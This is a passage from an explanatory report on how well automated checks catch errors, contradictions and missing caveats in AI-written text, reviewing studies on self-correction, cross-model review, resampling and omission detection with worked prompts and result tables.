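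The check is much less useful for the rest of the answer. Sentence 2 cites a paper that does not exist, so there is no source text to compare it with. The other four sentences cite nothing. If someone supplied the primer as a reference for them, the checker could flag sentences 1 and 3, which the primer contradicts.

### A supported claim can still be false

A support check does not test whether the source itself is correct. Goo and colleagues showed this with medical studies whose conclusions people had labeled yes or no. Their checker's verdicts agreed with those labels barely more than expected by chance (kappa 0.02).

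The cited source may be a poor one. Seo and colleagues judged that 27.1% of citations were to a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. Models that used sources accurately did not necessarily choose suitable ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of support failures, at 12.3%, but 30.1% of its citations were to unsuitable sources. GPT-5 had a support failure rate of 42.3%, but 8.0% of its citations were to unsuitable sources.

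A good source can also go out of date. A court decision that a higher court has overruled may still support a claim word for word. Verma's test does not cover this, so catching it requires a citator. Similarly, a description of AMD's design would support the claim that a machine with old, flawed firmware cannot pose as a patched one, but Shen and Qin's attack makes that claim false for the Milan chips.

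## Can a second reading by a model find contradictions?

In a second-pass check, a model rereads a finished text to look for errors or contradictions. The search for contradictions needs no source, because it compares the text's claims with one another. Its main limit is that it can't detect false claims that are consistent with each other. Sentences 1 and 3 of the sample answer (attestation proves that the model is safe, and the code has not changed since start-up) are both false, but even a perfect contradiction finder would pass them because they don't conflict.

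A checker can have a model read the whole text at once or compare claims two at a time. It can also ask the model the original question several more times and see whether the answers agree.

### One prompt for the whole text

The simplest design sends the complete text with an instruction such as this one:

```
The text below has numbered sentences. List every pair of
sentences that cannot both be true, and every pair in which
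one sentence promises something that the other rules out.
For each pair:
- quote the conflicting words from both sentences;
- name any outside fact that the conflict depends on.
Do not decide which sentence is right.
If there is no such pair, answer "none found".
```

A good reply on the sample answer would contain the following. It is an illustration, not a measured result.

| Part of the reply | Content |
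|---|---|
| Pair | Sentences 4 and 5 |
| Words in sentence 4 | "excludes physical attacks" |
| Words in sentence 5 | "protects the workload from an operator who tampers with the memory modules" |
| Outside fact | Tampering with memory modules is a physical attack |

The two sentences could both be true, since hardware might happen to stop an attack even if its designers don't promise that it will. A prompt that asked only for sentences that cannot both be true might therefore miss this pair. The quotations let a fixed rule confirm that the words are in the text, and the outside fact gives an editor something to verify. The prompt forbids the model to choose between the sentences because the answer doesn't contain the evidence for that choice. If the model resolved the conflict by deleting sentence 4, it would remove the true statement and keep the dangerous one.

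*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well prompts of this kind work on 449 documents with one inconsistent sentence each and 442 consistent documents. The documents average about 38 sentences. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, now an old model. The last column is the share of inconsistent documents for which the model also quoted the inconsistent sentence.

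| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Right sentence quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 76.3% | 39.9% | 53.6% |
| Several runs and a majority vote | 78.7% | 29.7% | 55.6% |
| The model reviews its own verdict | 67.0% | 14.4% | 49.0% |
| Delete flagged sentences, ask again, then filter | 76.3% | 39.9% | 57.1% |

With one prompt, the model flagged 76.3% of the inconsistent documents but pointed to the actual fault in only 53.6%. When a flag pointed to something else, an editor would look in the wrong place and might dismiss the flag as a false alarm.

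In the last method, which Tan and colleagues devised, a program deletes the sentences that the model flagged and sends back the rest, repeating this until the model flags nothing more. The model then rereads all the flagged sentences and keeps at least one. The first verdict does not change, so the method improves only the quotations. Self-review lowered both false alarms and detection, and with the weaker Llama 3.2 90B the detection rate fell from 61.6% to 26.7%.

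Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, took 257 AI conference papers and made 1,164 altered versions, each with one planted contradiction. Their reviewer, built on Claude Sonnet 4, reads a paper three times, first to outline it, then to take detailed notes with criticism, and finally to write the review. Four such reviews together caught more than 70% of the contradictions in the papers' main claims. This was better than earlier systems did, partly because of the newer model and partly because of the three readings.

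The detection rate was lower for altered claims that were further from the paper's main claims. This is a problem when checking high-risk text, where a dose or a firmware version may be a side detail.

The same system did much worse on real errors. Teo and colleagues ran it on papers withdrawn by their authors, and it identified the stated flaw in 16.1% of them, or 26.1% counting similar criticisms. Most of those papers were in mathematics and physics, while the system was built for machine learning, so the kind of error doesn't explain the whole drop. But planted contradictions seem easier to find. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 planted contradictions fitted poorly with the neighboring sentences, which gives a reviewer an extra clue.

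### Comparing claims pair by pair

A checker can instead split the text into claims and have the model compare them two at a time. With *n* claims there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 40 claims make 780 pairs and 100 claims make 4,950. If the model reads 200 tokens and writes 100 for each pair, the 780 pairs cost about $3.12 at the GPT-5.5 prices given earlier, or 47 cents with GPT-5.4-mini.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the cost. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs will produce about eight false flags in 780 pairs. If the text has one real contradiction and the checker finds it, only about one flag in nine is right.

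Putting everything in one prompt doesn't remove this growth, because the model still has to compare each claim with all the others. Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 22 tasks and lengthened the input from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. On tasks that need one look at each item, such as finding a fact, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79. On tasks that need comparisons between items, such as listing all contradictory claims, it fell from 0.85 to 0.51. Larger models may handle long inputs better, but when a model finds no contradictions, that result deserves less trust for a long report than for a six-sentence answer.

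The usual way to reduce the number of comparisons is to check each claim only against the few most similar to it. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) lists this among the standard methods. With five neighbors per claim, 40 claims need at most 200 comparisons. *CaseFacts* (2026), a test of legal fact-checking, offers some support for this approach. A model judged sampled pairs of claims from different court cases, and the contradictions clustered among pairs with a similarity of about 0.7 or more. The filter could still miss the pair formed by sentences 4 and 5 of the sample answer, which describe the same subject in different words.

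Some contradictions appear only when three or more statements are considered together. Suppose a leaflet states that each tablet contains 500 mg, that adults take two tablets four times a day, and that the daily maximum is 3,000 mg. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot, because the schedule adds up to 4,000 mg. A checker that compares statements only in pairs misses the error. Catching it requires either asking the model about the whole set or using a fixed rule that calculates the daily total.

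Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025), in *LegalWiz*, tested pairwise checking on 50 synthetic legal documents for a fictional aerospace company. They planted contradictions within single documents and between documents. Their checker works in four steps:

1. For each sentence, a search keeps up to five of the most similar sentences.
2. An entailment model labels each pair and gives its confidence.
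3. GPT-4o judges the pairs that the entailment model labeled as contradictions or was unsure about.
4. A weighted vote combines the two verdicts. With only two voters, this means that the more confident one wins when they disagree.

| Checker | Within a document: precision | Detection rate | F1 | Between documents: precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 37.3% | 81.6% | 51.2% | 16.0% | 66.7% | 25.9% |
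| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 76.3% | 75.3% | 31.9% | 88.2% | 46.9% |
| Hybrid | 89.5% | 89.5% | 89.5% | 66.1% | 76.5% | 70.9% |

The percentages for pairs between documents are based on 306 pairs, 51 of which were real contradictions. The entailment model flagged 212 pairs and was right about 34. The hybrid flagged 59 and was right about 39. Sentences from separate documents are harder to judge because they may only appear to concern the same thing. For example, two different reporting deadlines conflict if they apply to the same report, but an entailment model given only the two sentences cannot tell whether they do.

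These detection rates are probably too high. Mantravadi and colleagues built the test from the planted contradictions and pairs that at least one of the three checkers had flagged, so it left out any accidental contradiction that all three missed. Precision would also be lower on ordinary text, where real contradictions are rarer.

### Asking the same question again

Resampling means asking a model the same question several times and checking the answers for contradictions. This assumes that the answers will agree on facts the model has learned, while invented details will change from one answer to the next.

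SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, made the method popular. It samples further answers to the same prompt and tests whether they support each sentence of the first. Semantic entropy, from the same year, groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all mean the same, the entropy is 0. If eight share one meaning and two share another, it is 0.50, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

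Later systems also used agreement to decide, for example, when to stop sampling, pass a question to a stronger model or decline to answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well agreement indicates correctness. Students on a graduate course drew 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question and setting. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Agreement correlated with correctness, but weakly, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match).

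Agreement between answers was an especially poor signal of correctness for the most consistent model. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed on 77% of the science questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. A less controlled check on three Claude models found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent of the three, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

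Resampling measures how much a model's answers vary, so it misses an error the model makes every time. If a model has wrongly learned that a valid attestation report rules out later changes, ten new answers will all repeat the claim in sentence 3 of the sample answer, and the entropy will be 0. Resampling is more likely to catch the error in sentence 2, because the model may well invent a different paper each time.

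The 48% doesn't carry over directly to prose, because Ding's questions have short answers and a few of the answer keys may be wrong. The audit also found that agreement is useful for deciding when to stop sampling, since a rule that stopped once the answers converged needed 60% fewer samples and made no more errors. Checking a finished text by resampling also requires the original question and access to the model that answered it.

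### Does a fresh session or another model help?

A model that reviews its own text may repeat the mistakes it made when writing it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested two remedies: a new session without the earlier conversation, and a reviewing model from another company.

The experiment used 30 texts by Claude Opus 4.6, made up of ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each text contained five planted errors, each of a different type, for 150 in all. Each text was reviewed three times under each of ten conditions, for a total of 900 sessions. Song excluded 14 failed sessions and a run of 30 sessions whose origin was uncertain. The scores below are averages over the remaining 856 sessions.

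| Reviewer | What it saw besides the text | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | The original request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Nothing | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nothing | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| The writer, fresh session | Nothing | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| The writer, same session | The conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Nothing | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
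| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The original request | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The original request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| The writer as a sub-agent, in a new session | The original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The writer, second pass in the same session | The conversation and its first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Only the second pass in the same session differed significantly from the fresh session. Its prompt included a warning that something might have been missed and a request to look again, which mostly produced more false alarms. GPT-5.4's lead over the fresh session could be due to chance. Every reviewer found less than 40% of the planted errors on average.

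The results differed by kind of text. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 42.1%, against 24.5% for the writer in a fresh session. On code, the writer scored higher, at 40.7% against 37.2%. Tutorials are closer than code to the prose in which high-risk claims appear, but Song didn't test these differences for significance.

Detection also varied with the type of error. In this table the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 saw the original request:

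| Type of planted error | The writer, fresh session | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 48% | 35% | 48% | 58% |
| Internal contradiction | 37% | 33% | 38% | 53% |
| Context not handled | 13% | 9% | 9% | 26% |
| Recoverability gap | 19% | 7% | 16% | 34% |
| Missing functionality | 19% | 17% | 14% | 21% |

Even the best reviewer missed nearly half of the contradictions, and all of them were weak at noticing missing content.

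Two reviewers can find more errors than one if they catch different errors. In the first run, a fresh session of the writer matched 56 of the 150 planted errors, and GPT-5.4, which also saw only the text, matched 64. Both matched 35 of the same errors, so together they matched 85 (56.7%). Two fresh sessions of the writer together matched significantly fewer, 64 (42.7%).

If the two reviewers' errors had been independent, the pair would have matched about 64%:

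1 − (1 − 56/150) × (1 − 64/150) = 0.64

That would be 96 errors instead of 85. The shortfall means that the two models tended to miss the same ones.

The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from the difference between the models. One GPT-5.4 review matched as many errors as the writer's two fresh sessions combined. On the 29 texts with complete records, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair matched 82, which was not a significant difference. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

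The experiment has several weaknesses. One author ran it, building on his own earlier experiments. A program decided whether a reviewer had found an error, and nobody checked its matches by hand. It could count a comment as a find when the comment only pointed to the right line. It also counted real defects as false alarms if they had not been introduced deliberately, so the true precision may be higher.

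All the texts are in Korean, and the program partly looked for Korean keywords. In the first run, 20 of the writer's 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, which may have reduced the number of matches in that condition. The records of the writer's own reviews contain no raw model output, so nobody can verify them. The fresh session had 56 matched errors in the first run and 37 and 29 in the other two, and the headline comparison uses the first run.

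Song also reran the comparison on public data from another benchmark with older models. There, the mixed pair's detection rate was only 0.5 percentage points higher than that of two same-model reviews, well within the margin of error.

A different model also raises its own false alarms. By a rough keyword count, about 9% of the other models' false alarms came from gaps in their knowledge, and in most of these the model wrongly said that a real feature or tool did not exist. A reviewer whose training ended before a new chip came out could flag a correct sentence about it for the same reason.

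### The dispute over self-correction

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether a model can improve its own answers without outside help. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticize their answer and try again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On everyday reasoning, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to tell the model when to stop. With that help, GPT-3.5's mathematics score rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

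The difficulty seemed to be finding the error. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) reported that models could correct a mistake once they were told where it was.

Later work suggests that models have some ability to correct their own errors but often don't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models corrected the same error far more often when it was presented as someone else's output than as their own. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this difference, called the self-correction blind spot, averages 64.5% across 14 open models. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%.

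Song found a gain of only 1.5 points from using a fresh session, where the model receives the text as someone else's. The earlier result would suggest a large gain. An explicit request to look for errors may already have much of the same effect as "Wait", though neither experiment tested this.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the results. In tests of five models on several kinds of task, a second look helped most where the model could check an answer against explicit conditions. On logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify, it removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, the same model changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy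 fell by half a percentage point. The strongest model, Gemini Pro, gained little on most tasks, perhaps because it had fewer errors to fix.

By this account, finding contradictions is the kind of review a model does best, because most of the evidence is in the text. Asking "Is this dose correct?" gives the model nothing new to check the dose against. It is also safer for the second pass to flag claims than to rewrite them, because a needless rewrite can introduce an error into a sound text, whereas a needless flag only wastes an editor's time.

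### Different models make the same mistakes

A second model is a good safeguard only to the extent that it errs on different items from the first. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 items, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 and coincided 7.7 times as often as independent errors would.

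If two judges each err on 8% of items and their errors are independent, both err on 0.64% of items. If shared errors are 7.7 times as common as that, both err on about 5% of items, so when one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong roughly 60% of the time.

Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

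For the three judges this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Using models from different companies made little difference. The top models' errors overlapped much less with those of small open models, but the small models were also much less accurate.

The same happens when models answer questions instead of judging answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

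For a high-risk claim, flagging any disagreement is therefore better than letting the majority decide, although it will raise more false alarms. It still fails when every reviewer makes the same mistake, for example if they all accept sentence 3 as true.

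## Can a checker notice a caveat that is missing?

A missing caveat is harder to detect than an invented source or a wrong dose because the text contains no faulty words to find. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes checkers for medical chatbots that had to quote the offending words for each false statement. For an omission, the checkers gave only an explanation, a harm level and a confidence, because an omission concerns the whole answer. A fixed rule therefore has no quotation to confirm when a checker reports an omission.

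The open-ended question "Is anything important missing?" is also hard to answer. The model has to work out everything the text should contain and then identify what is missing.

### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) was the first clear measurement of how well language models notice missing text. It gave models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked them to list the deleted lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. A short program can do this task perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached an average F1 of 71.2, with 95.4 on number sequences but only 30.9 on code changes.

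The same models were much better at finding lines that Fu and colleagues had inserted. Three models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code, and their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when they had to find deletions instead.

Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deletions because of the attention mechanism, which relates each piece of text to the others. Attention can act on an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no position in the text to act on. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever a line had been deleted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. The result fits the explanation, although the markers also revealed how many lines were missing. A checker can't use this fix, because placing the markers requires knowing where text is missing.

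Newer models do better on the easy parts of the test. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a proposal for a standard way to describe AI tests, includes a rerun of the test with Claude Sonnet 4. The model scored about 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers, after the team split the work into chunks and reran the faulty ones. On code it scored only 23.4 or 44.7, depending on the prompt. It found over 90% of the deleted lines with either prompt, but it listed 13 to 26 lines per document as missing when fewer than four were.

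Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, tested how well GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku could find insertions and deletions in contracts, code and mathematics problems. Deletions were harder to find. Stray spaces inside words, which bad scans often contain, made deletions in contracts and mathematics problems even harder to find.

In all these tests, the model can compare the text with the complete original. Someone checking a chatbot's answer about attestation has no complete version to compare it with, and a caveat can be worded in many ways. Fu and colleagues therefore warn that even a perfect score on their test would not show that a model handles omissions well.

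### A test on clinical notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a more realistic task, checking clinical notes written by AI scribes. Some clinics use these programs to turn recorded consultations into notes. A second model can then compare each note with the transcript and flag problems. Fox and colleagues measured how often such a checker detects that a fact from the consultation is missing from the note.

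They needed notes with exactly one known fault. Notes by clinicians in public collections were unsuitable, since an audit found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in all 98 that they examined. They built their own pairs instead:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript, and three further model calls criticized the list.
2. The team used the list to repair the clinician's note, which became the intact version.
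3. They made a flawed copy by removing one fact, or by adding or altering one.
4. Models from different families verified the removals.

The last step rejected 44% of the attempts to remove every trace of a fact, usually because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

This produced 500 pairs, 298 with an omission and 202 with an added or altered statement. The main figures come from 495 of these pairs, which include 293 omissions and 112 different intact notes. None of the consultations involved real patients.

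Fox and colleagues then compared eight checker designs, one for each combination of three choices. The model was told to check either only whether the transcript supports the note, or also whether the note leaves out anything important. It gave either a yes or no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once or eight times, with the eight results averaged.

One measure of a checker is how often it scores a flawed note below the intact version of the same note, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The eight checker designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when content was added or altered, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was omitted.

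In practice nobody has an intact version of the note to compare against, so it is more useful to measure how often a checker flags a note on its own. The yes-or-no designs that asked about missing information flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the intact ones. The best of the scoring designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the intact ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

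All eight designs used the same GPT model. Two were rerun with a Gemini model and showed the same gap between catching added content and catching omissions. However, one of the two caught about 20% of the omissions, with at most 3.6% false alarms, so performance on single notes depends partly on the model.

The evidence is stronger for added errors than for omissions. On a separate set of errors labeled by physicians, the best design still ordered 83% of the pairs correctly. No comparable outside set exists for omissions, so those results depend on the team's own list of what each note should contain.

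### Remedies that did not work

Changing the prompt's wording helped a little. One checker, already in commercial use, had the line "omissions are NOT errors" in its prompt and caught 16.4% of the omissions. Deleting the line lowered this to 13.1%, and adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. All three versions also flagged 12.1% of the intact notes.

Asking eight times instead of once improved the ordering of pairs by an average of 0.036. Fox and colleagues also tried GEPA, an optimizer that rewrites a prompt based on its mistakes. Its best rewrite of the strongest design gained 0.004 on unseen consultations, far less than the usual variation between runs. More room to reason helped more, raising one design's score from 0.57 to 0.67 on a held-out set of 151 pairs.

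### Listing the facts first

What worked was to replace the open question with many closed ones. A closed question that asks whether one named fact or caveat is in the text is a presence check. The pipeline that Fox and colleagues built around such checks has four steps:

1. **List.** A model extracts the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
2. **Audit.** Another call removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
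3. **Check.** For each fact, a model decides whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all. Facts marked as absent get a second look.
4. **Decide.** The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

A typical question would be "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" This gives the model specific words to look for, and the flag shows which fact is missing.

The optimizer produced a similar method. In an early search, it wrote a prompt that tells the model to list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each one. The prompt did badly at first because the model was allowed almost no reasoning. When the model was allowed more reasoning and any score below 10 out of 10 counted as a flag, the prompt became the best detector in the study.

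The table compares the methods on the 495 pairs. The first two columns of figures give the share of pairs in the right order.

| Method | Added or altered content | Omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Unaudited list of about 62 facts | 0.712 | 0.809 | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Pipeline | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
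| Evolved prompt, majority of three runs | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The evolved prompt catches more than the pipeline and costs about a tenth as much, at $0.046 a note. But it returns only a number, so an editor has to reread the note to find what is missing. Its threshold also depends on intact notes scoring exactly 10, which each user would have to confirm on their own texts. The pipeline is poor at noticing false additions because they don't remove any fact from the list, so it also needs a support check.

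Most of the pipeline's gain comes from giving the checker a list of facts and asking for a separate verdict on each. On the held-out pairs, giving an ordinary checker the list but still asking for one overall score raised its result from 0.57 to only 0.63, while asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

The method for turning verdicts into a flag also matters. Intact notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and flawed notes contained 92.9%. The difference is small because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. On the held-out notes, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts. Both had a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

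Even the better method misses almost two-thirds of the omissions. These rates come from constructed notes with one planted fault each, and they are different on real notes.

### How far to trust the result

The pipeline lists facts and checks for them, and the test was built in much the same way, so the pipeline might have an unfair advantage. Fox and colleagues answer that the longer, unaudited list used different prompts and ordered the omission pairs about as well.

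A physician also read ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary checker disagreed. The physician, who did not know which checker had given which verdict or whether anyone had edited the notes, agreed with the pipeline on all ten. With so few notes, the 95% interval for the agreement rate is 72% to 100%.

The physician was Fox, who designed the study and works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI. This is a reason for caution, although the commercial checker that did so badly on omissions is also Composo's, and the team has released its pairs, prompts and verdicts. Fox's grades didn't always favor the pipeline either. In a blind review of ten facts that had triggered its flags, Fox rated only one as critical at first and six after looking at more context, but considered all ten clinically material.

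### A fact that survives elsewhere

Clinical notes often state the same fact more than once. In 57 of the 293 omission pairs, the main statement of the fact is missing but a full restatement remains elsewhere in the note. The pipeline caught none of these omissions. The evolved prompt caught four, which is about the rate at which it flags intact notes.

It is debatable whether these pairs are errors, since a reader who keeps looking can still find the fact. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the whole collection, the surviving mention is under a different heading. Suppose a leaflet's section on kidney disease says that patients with the condition may take only two tablets a day, while the dosing section gives everyone four. The leaflet passes a check that looks for the caveat anywhere in the text, but a patient with kidney disease who reads only the dosing section gets the wrong limit. Fox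 and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but have not tested this. For high-risk text, this would mean checking whether the caveat appears beside the claim that needs it.

### Two other ways to find omissions

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change the source instead of questioning the summary. Suppose a source states that nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well. The method changes this to "nearly two thirds" and measures how much less probable a language model finds the same summary:

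change = L(summary, original source) − L(summary, altered source)

L is the average log probability of the summary's tokens, given the source. A summary that repeats the "three quarters" should become less probable after the edit. If the summary never mentions the schools, its probability should stay almost the same, so a small change suggests an omission.

In a test on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one summary in each pair included a chosen fact and the other left it out. The area under the curve was 0.71 to 0.78 with one altered source and 0.76 to 0.83 when averaged over up to three. The best method that reads only the text, an entailment model, reached 0.64.

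A summary's probability also shifts when someone merely rewords the source. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of harmless rewording, the area fell to between 0.59 and 0.62, slightly below the entailment model's. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from shared wording. The method also requires the model's token probabilities, and the user has to choose the facts.

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, concentrate on that choice. Hospital records are too long for a summary to include everything, so a checker has to know what matters. Their system learns this from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past:

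1. A language model labels each sentence in the records of 5,000 hospital stays by whether the clinician's summary reflects it.
2. A smaller model learns from these labels to predict which sentences a clinician would include.
3. For a new stay, the smaller model picks the 100 most important sentences.
4. A language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one, and reports those it does not.

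A check takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries without knowing which system had made them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary for this check, compared with 3.32 for a system in which a language model judged importance. Both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.84 omissions per summary for this check and 0.68 for the other system.

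The review did not measure the detection rate, because that would have required the clinicians to read whole records. It also found that 44% of OmitEHR's suggestions were accepted by neither clinician. If clinicians habitually left something out, the system will learn to leave it out too. Attestation has no obvious equivalent of thousands of expert summaries, so a checker in that field has to get its list another way.

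### Presence checks on the sample answer

For the sample answer, the list already exists in the form of the six caveats on attestation. Each caveat becomes one question, such as this one for side channels:

```
Read the whole answer. How does it treat this caveat?
"Side channels may still leak data."

STATED   the answer contains the caveat, correctly stated
DENIED   the answer contradicts the caveat
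BOTH     one part states the caveat, another contradicts it
ABSENT   the answer does neither

Unless the label is ABSENT, quote the deciding words.
```

The correct label is ABSENT, since none of the six sentences is about side channels. The next table gives the correct labels for all six caveats, based on reading the answer by hand.

| Caveat | Label | Deciding sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attestation does not show that code is safe | DENIED | 1 and 6 |
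| 2. The measurement does not cover changes after launch | DENIED | 3 |
| 3. Side channels may still leak data | ABSENT | None |
| 4. A valid report is no protection against physical attacks | BOTH | 4 states the limit, 5 contradicts it |
| 5. For closed software, the user has only the vendor's word for what the code does | DENIED | 6 |
| 6. The evidence depends on the chip maker's keys, and researchers have forged reports | ABSENT | None |

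Anything except STATED is a flag, so the answer fails on all six.

The question has to contain the full caveat and ask whether the answer states it correctly. If the question is only "Does the answer mention whether code can change after launch?", the correct reply for sentence 3 is "yes", so the sentence would pass, as it did under the keyword rule for the same caveat.

A claim that is true but incomplete is harder to label. For example, "Side channels leaked data on some older chips" is true, but it omits that they may still do so. The "partly" verdict in Fox and colleagues' pipeline would fit this claim, and it should count as a flag when a claim is high-risk.

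A fixed list also makes the check cheaper. The pipeline cost $0.45 per note, and 90% of that was for extracting and auditing facts, which differ for every consultation. The caveats on attestation are the same for every answer, so someone can prepare and audit the list once.

### Who writes the list?

A presence check can find only the caveats on its list. If nobody listed side channels, an answer that never mentions them will pass.

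Asking a model to write the list brings back the original problem. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models judge single items with how well they write complete lists. In one task, the model received a short list of words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". It either judged the words one at a time or wrote all the words that fit. From the smallest to the largest model in one family, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

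Having a model review the finished list helps little. In the same study, the researchers added wrong items and removed correct ones. Models noticed the additions six to seven times as often as the removals. Once corrected for false alarms, the detection rate for removals was not clearly above zero.

Letting GPT-5.1 reason almost eliminated the gap between how well it judged and how well it listed on the word task, where a simple rule decides every case. No such rule generates the caveats on attestation, so the result may not apply to them.

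Models do much better when they can draw the list from a document and the list is allowed to be too long. When Fox and colleagues had a model extract facts from consultations they had written themselves, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the human authors' lists and added many others. Extra items are easier to deal with than missing ones because a reviewer can see them. A sensible procedure is to have a model draft an overlong list from several documents and let an expert cross items out.

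The choice of documents still limits which missing caveats a checker can notice. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* lists five things that attestation does not prove, but it omits physical attacks and forged reports. A checker built from that list alone would lack two of the six caveats. Like a fixed rule, the list also needs revision as researchers find new attacks.

A list can also be too long to be useful. The unaudited list of 62 facts led to flags on 98.7% of intact notes. When Fox and colleagues had their pipeline flag notes that lacked a merely supporting fact, it caught 59.0% of the omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the intact notes, because good notes routinely leave such facts out. An editor who acted on every flag would make the answer hard to find among the caveats. The sample answer has six sentences, and adding one for each caveat would double its length.

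Someone therefore has to decide which caveats are critical, and they need written criteria to do so. When two models graded the importance of clinical details without a rubric, their agreement was low (kappa 0.18). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, although the models and details also differed. For attestation, a workable criterion is whether the caveat might change the engineer's choice. Side channels could change the choice of a server for medical records, but they hardly matter for a server that holds only public data.

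Narrowing a claim is often better than adding a caveat, because a sentence that says only which software a server started with doesn't need a safety warning.

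## How do automated checks compare with human reviewers?

Human reviewers often miss most of the errors in a text, so it is fairer to compare a checker with what reviewers catch than with a perfect reading. Few studies have tested both on the same texts, which makes an exact comparison difficult.

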